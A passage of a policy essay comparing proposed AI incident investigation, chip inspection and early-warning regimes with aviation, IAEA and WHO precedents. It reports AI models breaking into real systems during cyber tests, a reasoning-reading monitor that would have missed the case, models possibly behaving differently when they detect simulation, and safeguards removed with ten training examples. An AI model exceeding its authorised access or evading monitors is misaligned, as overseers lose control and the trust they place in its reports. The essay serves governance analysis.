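In aviation terms, an airline investigated its own accident and the manufacturer wrote a separate report. Both were unusually open, but each had a reputation to protect. AISI has since given the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review.

Anthropic's other incidents suggest how much an outsider can add to an investigation. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, having concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as fake and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It had also found a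 fourth case, after noticing some overlooked transcripts while assembling records for METR.

Annex 13 addresses this problem by having investigators report the early facts first and the final explanation later, often a year later. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers a wide range of transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. But it runs for eight weeks unless both sides extend it, and Anthropic had to consent to all of it, whereas a crash investigator does not need the manufacturer's consent.

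AISI's access is voluntary too. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company released the model in September without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had skipped that step. AISI did include the model in its October experiments.

Other developers could still learn much from these reports. AISI advised evaluators to justify internet access each time they grant it and to watch tests as they run. Anthropic published the whole transcript of its most worrying case. It also reported that one kind of monitoring program, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of danger, would have missed the case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated. Any company that relies on such monitors can use that finding, but none has to say whether it has done so.

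### Lawsuits, secrets and a handful of companies

A candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. The central difficulty, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), is that the details that help prevent the next incident would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* likewise cites sceptics who fear that broad reporting duties would increase litigation.

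American law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can use the underlying facts, so victims can still sue. A similar rule for AI would protect an investigator's analysis without hiding a company's logs from a court. It should also exclude serious harm and deliberate violations, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System does, or companies could gain immunity by filing a report.

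Trade secrets look more manageable. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts while a larger group saw redacted ones. Their agreement did not cover the details of training, where AISI suspects the cause lies and where a company's most valuable secrets are. Annex 13 deals with a similar conflict by including the manufacturer's own state in the investigation. For an American model, US officials could examine the training records, like the national regulator in Trager and colleagues' "firewall". Foreign investigators would likewise have to trust what those officials reported.

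The small number of AI companies is a bigger problem for confidential reporting. NASA receives 100,000 reports a year, so a pilot is hard to identify once it has removed the name. In AI, a description of the model and the test would often reveal the company. Individual engineers would be even more exposed. They may fear their employer most, and an FAA-style waiver would not protect them from it.

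AI safety may depend less on people reporting their own mistakes, though. Airlines scan the data recorded on routine flights for unsafe manoeuvres that nobody reported. Anthropic ran a similar check on roughly 481 million transcripts when it searched for further incidents. A regulator could require such searches and collect the results, which would also give a better idea of how common a failure is than voluntary reports can.

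### A model leaves no wreckage

Investigators cannot open a model's weights and find the fault that led it to deceive someone, the way they can find a cracked bolt and explain how it broke. Anthropic had full access to its training data and still found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. The model's written reasoning is also questionable evidence of why it acted as it did, as Anthropic's revised account shows.

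AI investigators have one advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot repeat a crashed flight with one fact changed. AISI restarted Mythos 5 from the same point 225 times and varied the information it had. This was close to a controlled experiment, and it undermined the most convenient explanation, that the model had made an honest mistake about its target. But the repeats took place in a simulation, and a model may behave differently if it detects this.

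The findings may not stay useful for as long as those from air accidents, since airliner designs fly for decades and Mythos 5 had a successor by September. A fix for a peculiarity of one model could be useless within months. But AISI found the same pattern in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so at least some of the causes are probably shared, and the mistakes AISI made in running the test do not depend on the model.

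### Proposals for an AI investigation board

The idea of an ASRS for AI predates these incidents. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposed a voluntary hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but does not punish companies. Reporters could stay anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff, and those who shared their reports would get fuller access to other people's. The paper estimated the cost at $10–25 million a year and recommended legal protection against retaliation for employees, which would address the engineer's fear of their employer.

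By the autumn of 2026, the proposals had moved towards mandatory measures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, much as airliners must carry flight recorders, and make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it. They would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. GovAI suggests only pilot schemes for "safe harbor" protection from liability, which is sensible because nobody knows how much immunity AI companies would need to be candid.

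US agencies have adopted part of this approach. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. According to Hoefer, the guidance also covers near misses and asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and find root causes before restarting a system. Developers would still investigate their own incidents.

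Others want an outside investigator. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts have called for a new federal agency to investigate. StateScoop reports that a framework for Utah's AI testing programme would have companies pledge to publish investigation findings, as the NTSB does. In November, members of both parties proposed a federal cyber and AI review board, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

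The United States tried something similar in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled loosely on the NTSB and staffed by officials and industry executives. The board had no power to demand evidence, but in 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. By contrast, Congress created the NTSB and gave it subpoena powers and members with fixed terms. A board for AI would need at least the same powers and protections, because it would be investigating some of the country's most valuable companies and, in a case like AISI's, a government's own testers.

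An international AI body would not have to investigate accidents itself. ICAO rarely does, and its main contribution is to settle in advance who leads an investigation, who may take part and what they must publish. For AI, it is unclear even who should lead. In July an American model, running in a British test, attacked a project on an American platform, and the project's maintainer could have lived anywhere. "The state where the accident happened" could therefore mean any of three countries. States could agree that the country where the agent was running leads, and that the developer's country may send a representative and must supply the training records. They would also need an exception for cases in which the lead government had run the system, to keep that government from investigating itself, as Iran did.

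## Inspection and accounting: the IAEA model

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually want inspectors who would discover a dangerous project while governments could still stop it, rather than an investigation after something has gone wrong. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants to catch weapons programmes early, but it also works on nuclear safety, where it mostly gives advice.

### Safety advice and safeguards

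The IAEA's safety standards bind only the agency and the projects it assists. Foreign experts review a plant's safety only if its government invites them. In May 2026 a drone strike damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant then needed its emergency diesel generators. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, condemned the attack and visited the plant. He told the Board of Governors that the IAEA had trained the shift that handled the emergency (IAEA, 2026), but the agency could not protect the plant.

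Safeguards are compulsory once a state has signed a safeguards agreement, and they check only whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. An inspector measuring plutonium does not judge whether the reactor might melt down. Writing about AI often blurs this distinction between safeguards and safety. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and at one point describes safeguards as a check on the safety of power stations.

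An AI body could copy either role. Copying the first would produce something like the optional standards in OpenAI's September 2026 plan. To copy the second, states would have to agree on what inspectors should count.

### How the agency checks a state's accounts

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in peaceful use. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises each give the agency a list of facilities, and it chooses which ones to inspect.

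A state with a comprehensive agreement first declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Since 1992 the agency has asked for the design of a new plant as soon as the government decides to build it. Under the old rule, a state could wait to submit the design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

The state then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. It measures what enters and leaves each part of a plant and regularly takes stock of what is there. The difference between the books and the stock is the "material unaccounted for":

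*unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 310 kg. It should have 490 kg left. If its staff find only 487 kg, 3 kg of plutonium is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. At a large plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1%, the count could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for several bombs.

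The IAEA sends inspectors to check a plant's accounts. They compare the plant's records with what they find, count items and take samples. They also put tamper-evident seals on containers they have checked and install cameras, so that they need not measure everything again on the next visit. Most inspections follow a schedule, but some come at short notice. If the agency still lacks the information it needs, it can ask for a special inspection.

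The IAEA measures missing nuclear material against a "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The glossary also gives estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
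|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times help set the "detection time", which is the time available to notice a diversion before the state could convert the material for a weapon. They therefore also help determine how often inspectors must visit. The numbers are based partly on convention as well as physics. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that advisers proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines.

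When the Board of Governors reports a breach to the UN Security Council, the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement before the Gulf War of 1991, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. That November, a British minister told Parliament that their reports had shown no significant diversion, yet Iraq had been trying to build a bomb all along (Hansard, 1991). It had built a second set of nuclear facilities close to the ones the inspectors were visiting, according to Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that even after losing the war, Iraq listed 23 buildings at its main nuclear site in its declaration of April 1991 but left out uranium-processing plants elsewhere.

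The agency had learned little from its accounts about material that Iraq never declared. An article in the IAEA's bulletin later said that the whole community had been mistaken not to look for undeclared activities. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and lets inspectors into more places. They can also swab surfaces for traces of secret work. By 2024, 137 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

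In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the inspectors' chemical analysis indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme from 1994, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors later returned for a time but have been absent since 2009. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) lists expanded uranium enrichment at Kangson and a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and calls for the IAEA's return.

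The inspectors were right about North Korea but could not stop it. In Iran, they discovered secret nuclear work only after an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Inspectors then confirmed violations, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. The agency verified that Iran kept complying at first, but Iran then gradually stopped.

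On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025), but they stopped all work in the country when war resumed in February 2026. They have since inspected only the Bushehr power plant.

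Nobody outside Iran can now verify what happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) explains that inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not verified it since June 2025. That month, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing of Iran began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

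Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It also worries about the confidentiality of the agency's work, since the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme. Four Western governments replied in November that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out, and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Grossi says Iran is legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*). Iran could try to end that obligation by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a possibility that Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) discusses.

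An international AI body would have a similar problem with confidentiality. Its register of large data centres would also be a list of targets, especially if rival powers were threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A state might refuse inspection for that reason even if it had nothing to hide.

### What would an AI inspector count?

Copies of a model's weights are hard to count, so most proposals start with the chips used for training. The number of chips needed for a training run depends on its size, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run:

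*chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second × share of full speed × seconds)*

A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second spends much of its time waiting for data. If it achieves 40% of full speed, it would complete about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A developer would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in 90 days. Over a year, it would need only about 8,000.

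The figure also falls as technology improves. The next table shows what happens if chips become twice as fast, and if new training methods produce an equally capable model with a quarter of the compute. Both improvements are illustrative, but changes of this size are plausible within a few years.

| | Chips for a 90-day run | Chips for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Today's example | 32,000 | 8,000 |
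| Chips twice as fast | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Methods that need a quarter of the compute | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Both improvements | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its significant quantity for decades, and no new method will let someone build a bomb from a few grams. An AI body, by contrast, would have to keep revising its equivalent. After both improvements, a one-year run would need about the number of chips at which Trager and colleagues suggest a data centre should need a licence.

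The largest training runs are becoming easier to see. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations and thinks a run 10,000 times larger is possible by 2030. That run would take more than 60 million of the chips in the example 90 days, and Belfield expects such a data centre to use about as much electricity as a city of a million people. He wants the compute threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the newest models. This keeps the inspectors' workload small, but a threshold meant to catch a dangerous capability has to fall as training becomes more efficient, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

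Chips are easier to count than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Counting them avoids the kind of measurement error that occurs at large plutonium plants. Belfield proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip from factory to destruction, and thinks it could begin with reports from just six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC.

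Inspectors could detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a company says it has 100,000 chips but has moved 32,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see ten, picked at random from the registry, has a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 are missing, the inspector has to check about 300 for a 95% chance. Inspections would therefore take more work as secret projects come to need fewer chips.

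Smugglers already get some chips past controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a US prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, two-thirds of the number needed for the one-year run.

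A secret training run might last for months, which gives inspectors a chance to notice it. But a thief who has broken into a developer's computers can copy one terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and can use the model as soon as enough chips are available. No inspection schedule is fast enough to prevent that, so protecting the weights depends on the developer's own security.

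### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a perfect count of chips would not show how their owner uses them, since the same 32,000 chips could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The IAEA also has to look for secret production inside declared plants, but its inspectors can find physical traces of that work. A finished computation may leave only records that the operator controls.

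Researchers have suggested several technical checks. In one, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not return a solution in time, it may be running unreported work. The auditor learns nothing else about the computation. Response times can also help confirm where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. If a reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

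A more ambitious design from 2025, called FlexHEG, would put a second processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could enforce agreed rules and confirm, for example, that a model's training had stayed below a compute limit, without revealing how the developer trained it. Several governments could share control, so that none could change the rules alone. But the full design would work mainly on new chips, and older ones will remain in use for years. Its designers also concede that early versions may have to give up either some security or some of the more complex rules.

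Other work relies on secure enclaves, parts of a processor that keep their contents hidden from the rest of the computer and can sign a statement about which program they ran. Gomes reports that most of these systems still run on ordinary processors. In one set of tests, AI chips were on average about 12 times faster. Another project, published in 2026, moved enclaves with up to 16 kilobytes of stored data to a different machine in less than a second, while preventing anyone from keeping a working copy. The weights of a trillion-parameter model are about 60 million times larger than that.

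Cryptographers are also developing zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a calculation met some condition without revealing its details. Gomes accepts that nobody has yet settled how to apply such methods to the total compute of large training runs. Much of the preparation that Mauricio Baker's optimism depended on therefore remains to be done. For the next few years, an inspectorate would have to rely on registries, electricity records, visits and people willing to talk.

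### Belfield's answers to the critics

The agency Belfield proposes would set standards, monitor large AI projects and help spread the benefits of AI. It would examine companies and data centres directly and might eventually send its own inspectors, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would certify governments. Belfield sees the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, since an agency could start by comparing published documents and add audits later. He also answers three common criticisms of the IAEA comparison.

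Some critics say that the leading states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replied in 2024 that these states already share a concern about AI and national security, and that tests of new models would supply the missing evidence. Stronger evidence has since emerged, including OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra, but it has not led to agreement on what to do. President Trump rejected global regulation in the same month that OpenAI published the rating.

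Another criticism is that AI is intangible software. Belfield grants that this may be true of a trained model, but says that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. The supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use nuclear item under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making advanced AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. This answers the criticism well for training the largest models, but not for weights that someone has stolen or published. Belfield also says his plans would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for huge data centres.

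The last criticism is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield says most assessments consider it remarkably successful, citing a catalogue by Maas and Villalobos that is weak evidence on this point. The small number of nuclear-armed states is better evidence. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 of them by the 1970s, and today there are nine. American promises to defend allies and controls on nuclear exports also deserve some of the credit, so nobody can say how much of this is due to IAEA inspections.

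Belfield does not expect inspection to be enough on its own, so his plan also copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which supports the IAEA and has no equivalent for ICAO. Members of that treaty may supply nuclear material and certain equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. Belfield proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would sell advanced chips only to states that his proposed AI agency had found compliant. He argues that this would give members continuing influence, because chips soon become outdated and companies at the frontier have to keep buying new ones. Members would have less influence over a developer content with last year's capabilities, which would have less need for new chips.

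He also thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. This makes the nuclear comparison awkward, because if an AI treaty exempted the two leading powers, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts its five nuclear powers, inspectors would have no right to visit sites with about 90% of that computing power.

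### What other security agreements add

Wasil and colleagues therefore compare the IAEA with the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate controls on arms exports.

The main lesson is that an agreement needs some way to check whether members comply. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, and other governments learned its full extent only from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add checks. American officials worried about commercial secrets, and one objected that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities".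 An AI treaty with a compute threshold would face the same objection, because any site below the threshold could legitimately go undeclared.

The START treaties between the United States and Russia are the closest precedent for inspections between the United States and China. Each side let the other's inspectors visit its nuclear bases and, at first, watch some missile factories around the clock. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus. But the arrangement depended on relations between the two governments. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022, and six months later it suspended New START, the latest treaty, because of Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

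The OPCW has a stronger right of access than the IAEA. If one member accuses another of cheating, inspectors can arrive at short notice and the accused state may not refuse them. Only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection. But no member has ever requested such an inspection, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. Enforcement is also weak. Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining, and Russia protected it with vetoes in the Security Council.

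States with advanced nuclear industries hold 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that leading AI states might likewise get permanent seats or extra votes. They warn against requiring consensus for every decision, because Russia has used this rule to block updates to the Wassenaar control lists. An AI body would need to revise its lists far more often. It would also need technical staff good enough to judge new models, and Wasil and colleagues doubt that the best people would want to work for a body that only enforces rules.

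Five cases are too few to show which rules caused success or failure. Iraq deceived the IAEA despite regular inspections, so having some form of verification is not enough. The comparison is more useful as a list of questions that an AI treaty would have to settle in advance, such as whether a state may refuse an inspection and who decides what happens if it does.

### Graduated penalties for open-weight models

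Gomes wants to apply the IAEA's methods to open-weight models, which anyone can download. He would rather monitor chips than ban these models. He argues that a ban would push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, and would leave poorer countries dependent on a few foreign companies.

Under his plan, chips would automatically produce signed records of large training runs. An international body would use these records to check how much compute a developer had used, what type and size of model it had built, whether it had completed safety tests, and what limits it had set on the model's use. The body would conduct reviews on a regular schedule and look more closely if a report was missing, a pattern of computing was unusual, a credible tip came in, or a run exceeded an agreed size.

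The penalties would increase in steps. A first violation would bring more monitoring and an order to fix the problem. If the violation continued, the body would suspend the offender's certificate, which would limit its connections to approved computing systems. For serious or repeated violations, the body would refer the case to a separate enforcement organisation, and member states could cut off exports and access to shared computing power. These intermediate steps improve on a system whose main threat is referral to a divided Security Council. As with the IAEA, though, the harshest measures would depend on governments.

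Gomes also proposes safeguards against abuse, since a government that can switch off chips could use that power against critics or business rivals. Several states would have to approve any shutdown, independent auditors would see a permanent record of it, and the rules would lapse unless members renewed them.

The plan is weakest where open-weight models are most dangerous. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A job that small would never reach the threshold for a signed record. He would also tie the most capable models to approved chips so that nobody could run unauthorised copies. This is hard to reconcile with publishing their weights, because anyone who downloads them can use older chips that lack the controls. Someone who already has the model and enough of those chips would lose little if the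 body suspended a certificate.

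## Early warning and emergency declarations: the WHO model

IAEA inspectors look for what a government may be hiding, whereas the WHO relies mainly on governments to report their own outbreaks early, before anyone knows how bad they will be. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the regulations that govern this reporting bind 196 countries and require the WHO to run a global early-warning system.

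### From the hospital to the director-general

Every state must have a national contact point that the WHO can reach at any time. Hospitals and local health offices report unusual illness or deaths to higher authorities, and national officials must assess any urgent report within 48 hours. If they decide that the event may be an international health emergency, they have another 24 hours to notify the WHO. A government can therefore take up to three days to notify the WHO after its national officials first hear of an outbreak and still comply.

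Officials make this assessment with a decision form called Annex 2, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out in full. They must always notify the WHO of a case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new type of human influenza. For other events they answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
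2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Countries must notify the WHO if two of the answers are yes. They must always work through the questions for certain diseases, such as cholera, Ebola and yellow fever, and for any event of possible international concern whose cause is unknown. They cannot wait for a laboratory to identify the cause. An event can count as serious even when few or no people are ill yet, if the risk is large enough.

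Governments often keep quiet about an outbreak because they fear that other countries will stop trade or travel, but under the fourth question in Annex 2, that danger is a reason to report it.

A government cannot entirely block a warning by staying silent, because the WHO may also use information from news reports, scientists and other governments. The WHO must ask the country concerned to verify these reports, and the country has 24 hours to reply. Most of this work never leads to a declared emergency. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* counts 2,789 reports in the WHO's public outbreak bulletin between January 1996 and December 2019, or more than two a week. The WHO declared only eight international health emergencies between 2009 and 2024.

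The WHO director-general decides whether to declare an emergency. They first consult the government concerned, but its disagreement does not stop the process. A committee of outside experts, which should include at least one nominated by the affected country, advises the director-general. The country can present its case to the committee but cannot ask for a postponement. After a declaration, the director-general issues non-binding recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed.

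### Four questions about Wuhan

In December 2019 hospitals in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people, admitted several patients with unexplained pneumonia. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response describes what happened next in *COVID-19* (2021). On 24 December, doctors sent a sample from a patient who was not responding to the usual treatments to a private laboratory. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases, and the next day it announced 27 of them.

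The form in use at the time, WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, already covered events of unknown cause. On 31 December, officials could have answered its questions like this:

| Question | Evidence at the time | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | 27 cases of pneumonia in a densely populated city, with at least one patient resisting treatment | Probably yes |
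| Unusual or unexpected? | Doctors did not know the cause | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Wuhan had international flights, but nobody had found cases abroad or proved that the disease passed between people | Unclear |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | SARS, a similar disease, had led to travel restrictions in 2003 | Yes |

Two of the answers are clearly yes, so the form required notification, even though nobody had shown that patients could infect each other. The rule for diseases that governments must always report would not have settled whether notification was required. Its list includes SARS but not similar viruses, and sequencing had found signs of a new virus resembling SARS.

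If national officials heard of the cases on 30 December, they had until 2 January to notify the WHO. China first briefed the WHO on 3 January, after the WHO asked for information. On this reading, China missed the deadline by about a day, and most of the delay came later. The WHO had already learned of the outbreak on 31 December, when its office in China saw the city's announcement, its monitoring system picked up a translated news story, and health officials in Taiwan wrote to ask about the reports.

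### Thirty days to an alarm, then a lost month

The WHO alerted all governments on 5 January 2020. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, and a week later Chinese experts announced that the disease was passing between people. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree. It met again the following week and recommended a declaration, which the director-general made on 30 January. By then there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

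The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. Reported cases in China rose from 830 on 23 January to 20,471 on 4 February, doubling about every 2.6 days. More testing probably explains part of the rise. At that rate, reported cases grow about eightfold in eight days.

The WHO's director-general set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response at the request of member states, and the panel criticised both the organisation and its rules. It concluded that the regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". Officials had to work through requirements for verification and confidentiality while news and genetic data travelled around the world almost instantly. The panel also thought that the WHO could have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission until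 evidence showed otherwise, since a new respiratory virus usually spreads that way. It acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight.

Many governments then ignored the alarm. The panel calls February 2020 "a lost month", because most countries did little until March, when the WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic. The declaration of 30 January was already the strongest warning the regulations allowed, and the word "pandemic" had no legal meaning in them. By 11 March, 114 countries had reported a total of 118,000 cases. The panel says governments delayed because they did not understand the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting on uncertain evidence. It reviewed 28 countries' responses and found that those that acted early did much better. Several Asian countries could adapt plans they had made after SARS.

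An AI body could have the same two problems. Faster notification would help with the first, but a quick warning is of little use to governments with no plan for responding to it.

### What states changed, and who refused

WHO member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. Annex 2 now mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause", such as the one in Wuhan in 2019. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows some smaller edits, such as replacing "may" with "should" in the rule on sharing information. If a government refuses the WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should now tell other countries what it knows. The director-general can now also declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a disease that threatens to spread widely, overwhelm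 health systems and disrupt societies.

These changes are modest. States rejected a proposal for a lower level of alert, which would have given the director-general an option in January 2020, when the emergency committee could not agree. They created a committee to help countries apply the regulations, but made it "non-punitive". The WHO still needs a country's permission to enter.

A government can opt out of amendments by sending a letter before the deadline. The United States proposed a broad package of amendments in January 2022 but rejected the final version in July 2025, arguing that it would give the WHO undue influence over American health policy. South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries, reports that a few other governments also refused, mainly to assert their sovereignty over health, and calls the rejections "misguided". In all, eleven states rejected the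 amendments, though seven of them said they first needed their parliaments' approval. According to the WHO, the new text applied to 182 of the 196 countries.

The text of the regulations gives little support to the objection about sovereignty, because it still recognises each state's right to make its own health laws and leaves the WHO's recommendations optional, but the objection was politically effective. In January 2026 the United States left the WHO altogether, a year after President Trump gave notice. He had blamed the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its lack of independence from member states and the size of American contributions. The WHO lost its largest funder, but it can still learn of outbreaks from the rest of the world. An AI alarm system would suffer more from an American departure, because many of the leading developers are in the United States and would be the first to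 see signs of trouble.

### Ten AI incidents put to the test

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure like Annex 2 for AI and applied it to ten incidents. It sorts incidents into three groups. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international action is necessary. Assessors work through eight criteria:

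1. **Cause.** Did AI contribute to the incident, and how sure are the assessors?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
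5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a scale of one to five?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did the incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to escalation, an idea taken from the WHO's list of diseases that governments must always report. Otherwise the harm normally has to reach level four and be spreading across borders. These were the results:

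| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
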